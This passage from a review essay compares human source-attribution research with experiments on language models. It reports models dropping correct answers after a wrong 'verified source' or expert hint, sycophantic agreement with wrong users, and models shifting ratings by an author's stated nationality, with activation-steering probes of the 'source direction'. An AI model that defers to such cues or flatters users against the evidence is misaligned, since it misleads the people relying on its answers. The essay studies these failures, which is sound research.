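In all five models, hedged suggestions caused the fewest flips and the verified source caused the most, though the order in between varied. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged note and 21% after an assertive one, but 66% to 67% after notes that mentioned a verified source.

These wordings differ in more than the source's authority. "Might be" weakens the claim, and "strongly suggested" names no source. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, ran a cleaner test by changing only the endorser's rank. They told 11 models that a person of a given rank "thinks the answer is" a particular option, using four ranks each in mathematics, law and medicine.

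One of the models tested, a version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. When a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong option, its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points. A third-year student lowered it by 3.3 points, a chief resident by 9.3 and a board-certified physician by 35.6. The physician's endorsement also increased the model's confidence, concentrating its probabilities on fewer options. When a physician endorsed the right option, accuracy rose by 38.1 points.

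The pattern was less consistent in some of the other models. Qwen-2.5-14B answered more mathematics questions correctly when a source of any rank endorsed a wrong answer than when there was no endorsement. This may be because it had to pick a letter without any working and got only 29.5% right without an endorsement.

### Deferring to a source and agreeing with the user

Chatbots also tend to agree with users, even when the users are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, and developers increasingly train models against it. Kumar and Chopra asked whether deference to a source is the same tendency. They compared the verified-source note with a message in which the user wrote "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" followed by the same wrong answer.

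The user usually had less influence than the source. In GPT-OSS, the source raised the share of wrong answers by 79.3 percentage points and the user raised it by 20.8. The gap was wider in Grok, at 79.6 points against 0.8. In GPT-5.4, the source added 34.5 points, while wrong answers became slightly rarer after the user's claim. But the user had 85% as much influence as the source in Qwen3.5, OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini followed neither.

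This comparison does not isolate the effect of the speaker, because "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified" and the source's note came before the question while the user's claim came after it. A user's claim to expertise may also have little effect. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven small, older models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. No model's rate differed by more than 4.4 points between users who claimed to be beginners and users who claimed to be professors. The models agreed less when the opinion was someone else's ("They believe") than when it was the user's own ("I believe"). That is hard to reconcile with the strong effect of Kumar and Chopra's outside source unless the word "verified" accounts for much of it.

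A model that never gives way to a user cannot be corrected, so a low rate of agreement is not good in itself. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore challenged seven models both when they were right and when they were wrong. They measured how well each model told the two situations apart with a quantity from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of conversations in which the model gives way to a user who is right, F is the share in which it gives way to a user who is wrong, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A model that gives way to 84% of right users and 50% of wrong ones scores about 1, and a model that treats both alike scores 0.

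The two GPT-6 models in the experiment scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations. Llama 3.3 gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. Most of the other models tended to give way and scored below 0.9.

When users cited a textbook without reporting what it said, five of the seven models gave way more readily than they did to plain disagreement, and four of them became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Stronger wording had less effect. Only one model gave way more as the wording became more forceful, while the GPT-6 models gave way less. The increase with forcefulness that Kumar and Chopra found in open-weight models may therefore not hold for newer commercial ones, at least when the user makes the claim.

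### Finding the source inside the model

Kumar and Chopra also looked inside the models for the difference between source and user. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of the text as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which change with the context.

The researchers recorded these numbers for the same set of many questions with and without the wrong-source note. They then subtracted the average without the note from the average with it. This largely cancels out what is specific to each question and leaves the typical change that the note makes. That change is also a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow among the activations. They called it the source direction, and obtained a user direction in the same way from the user's claims.

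To remove a direction while the model is working, they replaced its activations h with

h′ = h − α(h · v̂)v̂.

Here v̂ is the direction, scaled to length one. The product h · v̂ measures how far the activations extend along it, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. In a two-number example with h = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0), setting α = 1 gives (0, 4).

The table shows how removing each direction changed the share of wrong answers in three models, in percentage points.

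| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source endorsed the wrong answer | Change when a user endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the source direction mostly affected deference to sources, and removing the user direction mostly affected agreement with users. If these were one tendency, removing either direction should have reduced both about equally. The separation is weakest in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

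Oddly, the two directions are almost parallel. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.90 and 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both consist mainly of a shared part that represents someone having endorsed an answer, with a small remainder that represents who did. In a further test, they used prompts that attributed the same claim to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". They computed a new direction from the difference between the two cases, leaving out the shared part, and used it to push the activations for the expert source towards those for the user. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap in deference without changing the prompt.

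Kumar and Chopra also produced the error by adding an "authority direction", which averages the effects of correct and wrong endorsements. Added to prompts that contained no note, it flipped 16.1% of correct answers in Qwen3.5 and 58.8% in OLMo-3.1. Disturbance alone is not enough to explain this, because random directions of the same length changed the results by only one or two points. The comparison was needed because each question offered only two answers, so any disturbance that dislodged the right one would tend to produce the wrong one.

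The method failed in two models. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general role as an assistant was meant as a control, but it reduced deference to the source by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction did (65.9 points). The effect therefore cannot be attributed to the source. In Gemma-4, the authority direction grew stronger with the wording of the note but had almost no effect on the answer. Removing it lowered the share of wrong answers from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding it flipped 10.6% of correct answers in one attempt and 1.7% in a repeat.

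In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) measured how a physician's wrong hint changed three smaller models' activations on each medical question. Adding a question's own change to the activations for the same question without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average change across all questions did no better than adding a random direction. They conclude that models have no general "trust more" direction.

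The two results may be compatible. Joswin and colleagues computed their activation differences late in the model and at the end of the prompt, where the activations may already encode the letter the physician named. Averaging over questions would cancel out the letters. Kumar and Chopra mostly worked with other positions, and their clearest results came from removing a direction rather than adding one.

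Removing the authority direction cut Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2% when it was given a note from a source that was wrong. The researchers did not test whether the model could still learn from a source that was right, so this is not yet a remedy. A model that ignored every source would do just as well on their measure.

### When the source comes with a number

A note that calls a source "verified" implies that someone has checked it, so a model that takes the note at face value can reasonably follow the source. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, stated the source's reliability outright. They gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, and added that "a source that is correct 20% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option. Other versions said 50% or 90% but named the same wrong option for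 each question.

Among questions that a model had answered correctly without a note, it switched to the source's wrong option this often:

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable | Model's own accuracy with no note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 43.2% |

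Gemma's behaviour is arguably the most sensible, though it looks the most gullible in the 90% column. It mostly ignored a source described as usually wrong and often followed one described as usually right. A source that is right 90% of the time is far more accurate than any of these models were on these questions, so a model unsure of its own answer would gain by adopting the source's. The models could not know that the researchers had always attached the number to a wrong option. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore do not call the switches excessive deference. How much weight a source deserves depends on the model's confidence as well as the source's record, as discussed later under the Bayesian standard.

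Qwen's behaviour is harder to defend, because it followed a source that is right 20% of the time about as often as one that is right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 also barely responded to the source's accuracy, but it rarely switched at all.

Two features of the design make the figures look worse for the models. First, the researchers counted only questions the model had already answered correctly, so following the source could never help. When a "subject expert" endorsed the *correct* option instead, accuracy across the four models rose to 84.9%, from about half with no note. Second, a correct answer without a note may have been a lucky guess. Each model switched more often on questions that the other three tended to get wrong. In English, the rate was 6.6% on easy questions and 27.8% on hard ones, although the second figure is imprecise. A model should rely more on a source when its own answer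 is uncertain.

Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence, so the smallest figures, such as Claude's 2.6% and 2.1%, may be noise. The models also had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

The same experiment tested sources whose reliability was not stated. The models adopted the wrong option 41.1% of the time when a subject expert had chosen it, but only 12.5% of the time when "most people" had. GPT-5.4 followed the expert in 17.0% of cases, compared with the 44.7% that flipped after Kumar and Chopra's verified source. The questions and answer formats differ too much to attribute the difference to one word, but a model's measured rate of deference depends on how the researcher asks.

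### Recognising a good source and relying on it

The number may have had no effect on Qwen's answers because the model does not identify which source is better. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this possibility in 13 models. In invented scenarios, two sources gave conflicting reports. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it supported. Then they swapped the records.

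Nearly all the larger models could identify the better source, but they differed widely in how much this affected their choices. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records changed its choices by 0 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and the swap completely reversed its choices, a change of 100 points. Claude Opus 4.7's choices changed by 33.0 points and GPT-5.4's by only 6.3, which fits GPT-5.4's small response to stated reliability in the other experiment.

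This indifference depends on the prompt. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Setting out the facts as a structured record and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points.

Models also judge a source by how rigorous it looks. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley had six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of some quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The model then gave its own estimate. They measured a source's pull on a scale adapted from research on how people take advice:

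(model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (the source's estimate − average of the other sources).

A value of 0 means the model stayed with the others, and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. Values in between show partial influence, which a count of switches misses.

A source had much more influence on models when it came with a plausible description of its method, and still more when it included statistics, even impossible ones. One source, for example, claimed a margin of error dozens of times too small for its sample of 2,400. Across the models and topics, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. When asked to review such a claim by itself, models usually spotted the flaw, at least in the easier cases. In the chat, they seldom mentioned the flaw, and even when they did, they often still relied on the source.

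### The comparison with people

Sources with more authority usually have more influence on both people and models. In Hovland and Weiss's study, trusted sources changed more opinions than distrusted ones, and a physician sways most models more than a medical student does. Both people and models also rely more on the source when the content is hard to judge. Chaiken and Maheswaran's attentive readers relied on the source when the product description was ambiguous, and Ravikiran and Vohra's models followed sources more on hard questions.

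The sizes of the effects are not comparable. The Yale students read whole articles on open questions, and the researchers counted net changes of opinion. The models saw a one-line note with no argument, on questions with a settled answer. None of the model experiments described here put its questions to people, so nobody knows how many people who can name the planet that Ophelia orbits would change their answer because a "verified source" says Saturn.

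Giving people the same trivia questions and notes would answer this and let researchers compare people's responses with the models' item by item. Each model would need its own comparison, because an average of Gemini's 0.6% and Grok's 87.5% would not accurately describe either model.

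## Party and group labels: what they do to people's agreement

The name of a party, religion or nation mainly shows readers which side the author is on, whereas an expert's name gives them some reason to think the author knows the subject. Political scientists call a label that names a party or one of its politicians a party cue. They have long known that people tend to support a policy more when their own party backs it, but they disagree about why. People may adopt the party's view out of loyalty or treat it as information about the policy.

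### Harmless sayings

If people use a label only to learn what a policy contains, the label should matter little for a saying that hardly anyone finds controversial. Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues tested such sayings in *The source attribution effect* (2018), with four experiments on 2,182 people from Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and every experiment had a blind condition.

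In one experiment, 554 atheists from a German-speaking Facebook group and 220 Christians from church congregations rated twenty sayings, twelve from little-known Old Testament verses and eight from Greek philosophers. Half of the conditions presented all twenty as Bible verses, and the other half named no source.

| Sayings | Atheists, blind | Atheists, "Bible" | Christians, blind | Christians, "Bible" |
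|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight agreeable verses | 4.85 | 4.47 | 5.36 | 5.74 |
| Four disagreeable verses | 1.58 | 1.55 | 2.23 | 2.40 |
| Eight Greek quotations | 3.59 | 3.63 | 3.90 | 4.41 |
| All twenty | 3.70 | 3.56 | 4.19 | 4.59 |

Over all twenty sayings, the Bible label widened the gap between Christians and atheists from 0.49 to 1.03 points. It lowered atheists' agreement with the agreeable verses by 0.38 points and raised Christians' agreement by the same amount. On the Greek quotations, it changed only the Christians' ratings. It did not reliably change either group's ratings of the disagreeable verses, one of which threatens a man with death for letting another go free. Christians rated these verses low enough to leave plenty of room for an increase, so even a source they revere did not raise their agreement with every statement attributed to it.

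Another experiment, with 162 British and American atheists, compared the Bible with the Tanakh, the Jewish scriptures that largely overlap with the Old Testament. The atheists rated the same verses at 4.12 when they were attributed to the Bible, and at 4.45 both when they were attributed to the Tanakh and when no source was given. The difference between the Bible and no-source ratings just missed statistical significance. Hanel and colleagues conclude that these atheists dislike the Bible in particular rather than scripture in general, although some of them may not have recognised the word "Tanakh".

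In the week before the 2016 US presidential election, the researchers asked 623 Americans to rate eight quotations from Democratic politicians and eight from Republicans. They chose quotations whose content did not reveal the speaker's party, such as Hillary Clinton's remark that "American politics is always an open competition". Participants saw a quotation with its true author's name, the name of a politician from the other party, or no name.

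The table, calculated from the study's regression results, shows how much agreement rose with each step towards the Republican end of a scale of political views. A negative number means Democrats agreed more.

| Who really said it | No name | Democrat named | Republican named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.16 | −0.56 | 0.59 |
| Republicans | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.55 |

The two rows are nearly the same. Which people agreed with a quotation depended on the name attached to it and hardly at all on who actually said it.

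In the last experiment, 632 Britons rated statements of widely shared values, such as the importance of treating everyone equally. Some saw the statements attributed to Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, some to Theresa May, then the Conservative prime minister, and some saw no name. Corbyn's name raised agreement among Labour supporters and lowered it among Conservatives. May's name did not reliably widen the gap between the parties, compared with no name. Even so, average agreement with every statement stayed above the midpoint of the scale under both names.

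### Welfare policies under party labels

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen asked whether a party cue could outweigh the content of a policy proposal. He recruited 79 psychology students who had strong views on welfare and were firmly liberal or conservative, and had them read what looked like a newspaper report.

Half read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, with full medical insurance, food stamps and job training. The others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month and stopped after a year and a half. No existing American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. The report also stated either that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives supported the plan and only 10% of Republicans did, or the reverse. These are the students' average ratings, from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour):

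| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Harsh, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Harsh, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals supported even the harsh plan when Democrats backed it, and conservatives supported even the generous one when Republicans did.

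This experiment had no blind condition, so Cohen added one in a second experiment with 54 liberals. With no party named, they preferred the generous plan, rating it 4.75 and the harsh plan 3.31. The harsh plan's rating rose to 5.00 when Democrats backed it, and the generous plan's rating fell to 3.20 when Republicans backed it. These shifts of +1.69 and −1.55 were each slightly larger than the 1.44-point gap between the plans when no party was named. Conservatives in a third experiment reversed their preference in the same way.

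The reports in the first two experiments also quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan, and these arguments may have persuaded some students. So Cohen ran another test, with 29 liberals, in which the report gave only the percentages. Democratic opposition still lowered the generous plan's rating, from 5.20 to 4.07. All these samples were small, and the students were much more partisan than most people.

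Students did not think that their party had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated how much various things had contributed to their opinion, from 1 to 7. They gave 5.71 to the details of the proposal and 5.88 to their own philosophy of government, but only 3.25 to what the typical Democrat or Republican believes. In the second experiment, students who had learned the parties' positions did not rate this influence reliably higher than students who had not. The denials persisted when Cohen had students seal anonymous answers in envelopes, which suggests that they were not just trying to look independent in front of the experimenter. Students did expect other people, especially their political opponents, to be influenced by their party.

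Cohen's explanation is close to Asch's view that a name changes what a statement means to the reader. His fourth experiment asked 49 liberals about a job training programme. When they read that Democrats opposed it, they supported it less and rated it as more conservative. They also wrote more about menial work and low pay and less about good jobs. The positivity of their thoughts accounted for almost half of the label's effect on their attitudes. As with Asch's interviews, it is unclear whether the thoughts produced the attitude or justified it afterwards.

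Some students read a version of the report with vague appeals to principle, and others read one with scientific evidence that the programme worked. Democratic opposition made the vague arguments seem weak, but students judged the evidence just as strong as when no party was named. Support for the programme fell in both groups. A party cue can therefore lower agreement ratings without changing ratings of argument strength.

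### Peace plans from the other side

In negotiations, people can also use a label to judge who is likely to gain. Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and their colleagues coined the term "reactive devaluation" for the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In the 1980s they asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When they attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly. The figure was 80% when they attributed it to neutral analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

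*Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reported the same tendency in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan by their own government less favourably when they believed that Palestinians had written it. In a second experiment, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when it was attributed to the other side.

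Participants' judgements varied with their political views as well as their nationality. Maoz and colleagues also attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which at the time favoured compromise. Arab participants thought it relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries, and so did Jewish hawks, who opposed compromise. Jewish doves, who favoured compromise, did not. The hawks were judging a proposal attributed to their own government, but they did not trust that government to represent their interests.

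That kind of distrust can be rational. A peace plan leaves many questions unsettled, including how each side will interpret and enforce it. If an adversary has studied the plan and wants it, a reader who cannot work out all its consequences has some reason to suspect that it serves the adversary. This reasoning fails when people assume that whatever helps one side must hurt the other, because both sides can gain from peace.

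### Loyalty or information

The loyalty explanation usually rests on Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory, which holds that people draw part of their sense of who they are from their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others. Dan Kahan adds a practical motive, which is that people avoid beliefs that could alienate them from those whose support they need. He calls this identity-protective cognition. He and his colleagues found that people who were good with numbers interpreted data on a skin treatment more accurately than others did, but were more divided along political lines than others when the data concerned gun control.

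On the other account, people use the party's position to fill gaps in what they know. Few voters have studied a tax bill, but a voter who shares most of a party's aims can reasonably guess that a bill it supports will serve those aims, much as they might rely on an expert's endorsement.

Many of the results above fit both accounts. In experiments by Wyer (2010), described by Hanel and colleagues, a party label mattered for arguments about euthanasia but little or not at all for arguments about how many credits students must earn. This could be because loyal Democrats have no party line to defend on credits, or because Democrats looking for information would learn nothing from the label on that issue.

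Adding detail about the policy distinguishes the accounts better. If people use the label to fill gaps in their knowledge, it should matter less once those gaps are filled. In research described by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), Democrats choosing between sales and income taxes favoured whichever one their party backed. They stopped doing so when they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Party cues also mattered less for a policy whose ideological direction was obvious.

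Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, varied information and effort separately in two large experiments. Policy information weakened the influence of party cues, which favours the information account. Getting people to think harder did not weaken it, which counts against the idea that people follow their party merely because they are too lazy to think. Similarly, instructions to think carefully made no consistent difference in the American quotations experiment.

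*Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) provides the strongest evidence for loyalty. It used real statements by Donald Trump, who had taken both liberal and conservative positions. Republicans who called themselves conservative became more likely to endorse a liberal policy when they learned that Trump supported it, although the policy's ideology should have pushed them the other way. But they may also have trusted Trump's judgement of what would work, and people who knew little about politics were among the most responsive.

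Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether party loyalty stops people from taking in opposing arguments. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes their survey of more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters on 24 issues. Before giving an opinion, participants saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither.

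Suppose average support is 5.0 among people shown neither the message nor the leader's position, 4.5 among those shown only the message, and 5.4 among those shown only the leader's position. The message lowers support by 0.5. If it works equally well on people who know the leader's position, support among those shown both will be 4.9. If loyalty makes them ignore the message, support will stay at 5.4. In the actual experiment, the leader's position changed opinions, but the message changed them by a similar amount whether or not participants knew that position. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the experiment and confirmed the result.

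Rand and Tappin, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, conclude that partisans treat cues and arguments as two separate pieces of evidence. The experiment rules out a large distortion in how people process these messages, but it doesn't rule out loyalty, because someone who adds half a point to whatever the leader supports, purely out of loyalty, would produce the same pattern. Also, none of the messages had a rival as its author. In an older experiment by Diane Mackie and colleagues, strong arguments persuaded students more than weak ones only when the arguments came from a student at their own university.

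Other evidence is just as mixed. Guntermann (2019) argues in *Experiments on Party Cue Effects* that most studies assume that party identification causes cue effects without showing it. Kahan's account would suggest a larger effect among people who fear reproach from fellow supporters. Hanel and colleagues did not find one, though they measured this fear with only two questions. By contrast, Diogo Ferrari found that warning partisans about the bias weakened it, according to National Affairs. People who regarded their party's view as good evidence would have less reason to correct for it.

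### Party cues beside policy content

Cohen's students gave party more weight than content, but not every experiment has found this. John Bullock reported in 2011 that when people had a description of a policy, it affected their attitudes at least as much as the parties' positions did. By contrast, in Berinsky's 2009 experiment with 4,019 American adults, changing both parties from opposing to supporting a military intervention raised support by 12% to 22%, while changing the reasons for it and the likely casualties moved support by 5% to 12%.

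These figures don't support a general ranking, because each depends on how different the experimenter made the policies and how united the experimenter made the parties. Although Cohen combined near-unanimous parties with committed partisans, his result is still striking because his two plans were very different.

### Speaking against one's own side

Cohen also found, without having predicted it, that students on average rated a plan higher when it went against the expected position of the party backing it. Averaged over all students, the generous plan scored 4.94 with Republican backing and 3.88 with Democratic backing, while the harsh plan scored 3.70 with Republican backing and 4.59 with Democratic backing. With Democrats as source A and the generous plan as text 1, the interaction is (3.88 − 4.94) − (4.59 − 3.70) = −1.95. It would have been positive if students had preferred plans that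 fit their source.

One explanation is that a position against the speaker's interest seems more sincere. In a classic 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster and colleagues found a convicted criminal persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power. Surprise may also attract attention. *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments in which readers thought harder about stories that contradicted what they expected from a news outlet. They became better at rejecting false claims, so an unexpected position can lead readers to scrutinise a claim more closely instead of believing it more easily.

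A 2023 experiment used speeches for and against immigration by both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. Participants heard either the leader himself or an actor reading the same words. The leader's identity added to the effect of the words only when he gave members of his own party an unexpected message.

Evidence from outside the survey is weaker. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) reports a $100,000 YouTube campaign that showed Trump recommending COVID-19 vaccines. Vaccinations rose by an estimated 103 per treated county, but the one-tailed p-value was 0.097, so the increase could plausibly be due to chance. The estimate also can't show whether any effect came from the surprise of the message or from Trump's popularity.

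Attributing an unexpected position to a source does not increase agreement if readers refuse to believe that the source took it, as six of Asch's students did with the business leader's statement. In the British experiment, the names Corbyn and May had the least influence on participants who doubted the quotations were real, though this held for only one of two sets of statements. Readers who do believe the label may turn against the speaker. People often judge a deviant member of their own group more harshly than an equally deviant outsider, which José Marques and colleagues called the black sheep effect.

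## Party, nationality and institution labels: what they do to models' ratings

In experiments so far, party and nationality labels have large effects on models' ratings mainly when a text is not what one would expect from its named source. There is little sign that models favour a side of their own. A language model has no party or social ties to protect, so one might expect it to use a label only as information about the text, but a model trained on the writing of loyal partisans could reproduce their reactions.

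### Ten labels on 4,800 statements

The fullest evidence on nationality comes from the 192,000 ratings that Germani and Spitale collected. They tested o3-mini from OpenAI, Grok 2 from Elon Musk's company xAI, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek Reasoner from China, in versions from November 2024 to January 2025. Each model first wrote 50 paragraphs on each of 24 topics, setting out "the right position to hold". Every model then rated its agreement with every paragraph once under each of ten conditions:

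- no source (the blind condition)
- "a person", or a person from the United States, France or China
- an unspecified language model
- one of the four models by name, with its country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China"

In the blind condition, average agreement was mostly above 90 out of 100, whichever model had written the text. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the popular view that AI systems from different countries hold rival ideologies. Because ratings had little room to rise, a label that only made them more erratic would lower the average, so drops of a point or less mean little.

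The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's fell the most, by 6.18 points compared with the blind condition. About half of that drop came from three of the 24 topics: Taiwan's sovereignty, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza. The table shows the change on those three topics, next to the change from the "language model" label across all topics.

| Model | "A person from China", three international topics | Unspecified language model, all topics |
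|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 | −0.53 |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 | −0.34 |
| Mistral Large | −4.51 | −0.85 |
| o3-mini | −2.64 | +0.60 |

Mistral's drop of 4.51 points was not statistically significant, although o3-mini's smaller drop was. This can happen when the ratings of a few statements fall a lot and the rest barely change, because the test Germani and Spitale used for such data compares the order of the ratings rather than their averages.

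Even the three international topics differed greatly. Under the Chinese label, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23.19 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.17 on Gaza. Each topic had the same number of statements, so the average fall on Taiwan must have been about 51 points. Germani and Spitale describe several individual cases:

| Rater | Statement | Rating under "a person" | Rating with a nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
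| DeepSeek | Taiwan is a sovereign state (written by Grok 2) | 85 | 0 (China) |
| DeepSeek | Russia is to blame and Ukraine deserves support (written by DeepSeek) | 95 | 15 (China) |
| DeepSeek | The media should be free of government control (written by o3-mini) | 95 | 20 (China) |
| Grok 2 | Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded (written by DeepSeek) | 95 | 0 (United States) |

They picked these examples for illustration, and each number is a single rating. Still, ratings on Taiwan fell by an average of 51 points, so large drops like the one in the first row cannot have been rare on that topic.

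Whether the label named a human or a machine mattered much less. Most of the models agreed slightly less with statements attributed to an unspecified language model than with those attributed to "a person". But the three models that gave lower ratings under the language model label than in the blind condition also gave slightly lower ratings under the "a person" label. In o3-mini, both labels raised agreement, by 0.67 points for a person and 0.60 for a language model.

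Three of the models also agreed less with statements when told they had written them than when told nothing, and only o3-mini agreed slightly more. Satla and Nagaraj found a small effect in the other direction when models rated the reliability of answers. Compared with an anonymous attribution, labelling an answer with the model's own name raised its rating by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, and labelling it with another model's name lowered it by 0.05. Both figures are barely distinguishable from zero.

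All the figures from Germani and Spitale come from their May 2025 preprint. The journal version, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), has the same design and reports the same fall when statements are attributed to a Chinese author, again largest in DeepSeek. The University of Zurich's news release about the journal version, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports a fall of up to 75% for DeepSeek on topics such as Taiwan, but doesn't explain whether that figure is for one statement or an average.

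### Dislike of the source, or a clash with it

Germani and Spitale call the effect an "anti-Chinese bias". They think it arises because the models associate an author with the position of their country's government and then rate the text from that position, rather than from hostility to Chinese people. On this account, a statement supporting Taiwanese independence gets a low rating when its author is labelled Chinese because Beijing would reject it.

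The differences between topics are evidence against a general dislike of Chinese authors, which should lower ratings on every topic. The Chinese label had no visible effect on ratings for climate and energy policy. Among the three topics on information, it had a strong effect on media freedom but no significant effect on health misinformation or the regulation of social media. On Gaza, both DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors than in the blind condition, and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. On healthcare, the American label lowered ratings the most, especially in Grok 2, an American model.

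DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was the harshest towards Chinese authors, and Grok 2, an American model, was the harshest towards Americans on healthcare. This is almost the reverse of what loyalty to one's own group would predict.

Some results fit the explanation less well. The Chinese label also lowered ratings on public health, where a clash with Beijing's positions is less obvious, although one of the public health topics was government surveillance and data privacy. And many Americans want publicly funded healthcare, so if Grok 2 was applying an expected American view, it seems to have based that view on the country's existing health system rather than on public opinion.

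The models' written explanations support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. When DeepSeek rated the Taiwan statement at 85, it wrote that the text "overlooks One-China policy complexities". When it rated the statement at 0, it wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to uphold the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. However, the prompt asked for the rating before the explanation, so Grok 2 and Mistral, which do not reason before they answer, would normally have produced the number before any of the explanation.

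At least three other mechanisms could produce the same ratings. A model might judge it unlikely that a Chinese person wrote the text and lower its rating for that reason. It might misread the task and rate how well a text "written by a person from China" fits its author, instead of how far it agrees with the text. Or the word "China" next to a sensitive topic might trigger whatever DeepSeek's developers trained it to do on such topics, regardless of who the author is.

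The last possibility has some support. Germani and Spitale saved the reasoning that DeepSeek produced before answering, and found a conflict in it between the quality of the argument and the official Chinese position. DeepSeek also rated a pro-independence text by Grok 2 at 50 in the blind condition, but at 0 when a label containing the words "from China" attributed the text to DeepSeek itself. Grok 2 also rated its own texts on international politics lower when they were labelled as DeepSeek's. But a reaction to the word "China" cannot explain why texts on healthcare got lower ratings when they were attributed to American authors.

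The experiment cannot separate these mechanisms, because the models wrote all the statements as positions they considered right, and few of those were ones a Chinese official would endorse and a typical model would reject. A further test could add statements in favour of unification with China, which start from low blind ratings and have room to rise. If a model adopts the view it expects of the source, the Chinese label should raise their ratings. If it only penalises texts that seem misattributed, the label should barely change them, and if it marks down Chinese authors whatever they write, the ratings should fall. To test for a reaction to the word itself, the prompt could mention China in another role, for instance by naming a Chinese translator.

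### The same argument from pacifists and Republicans

In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) extended the question from nationalities to parties, think tanks and public agencies. He asked models how strong an argument was, not whether they agreed with it.

He began with 26 exploratory runs using Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic in which one model prompts another and a third scores the conversation. The prompting model gave the other a short policy argument to rate for strength from 0 to 1, then gave it the same argument attributed to a series of German or Swiss sources. The table shows the ratings in two runs for the argument that hostile uses of AI and threats to national security are the main AI risk for governments to address.

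| Source | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| "Policy researchers" | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Defence politician from the centre-right CDU | 0.70 | 0.80 |
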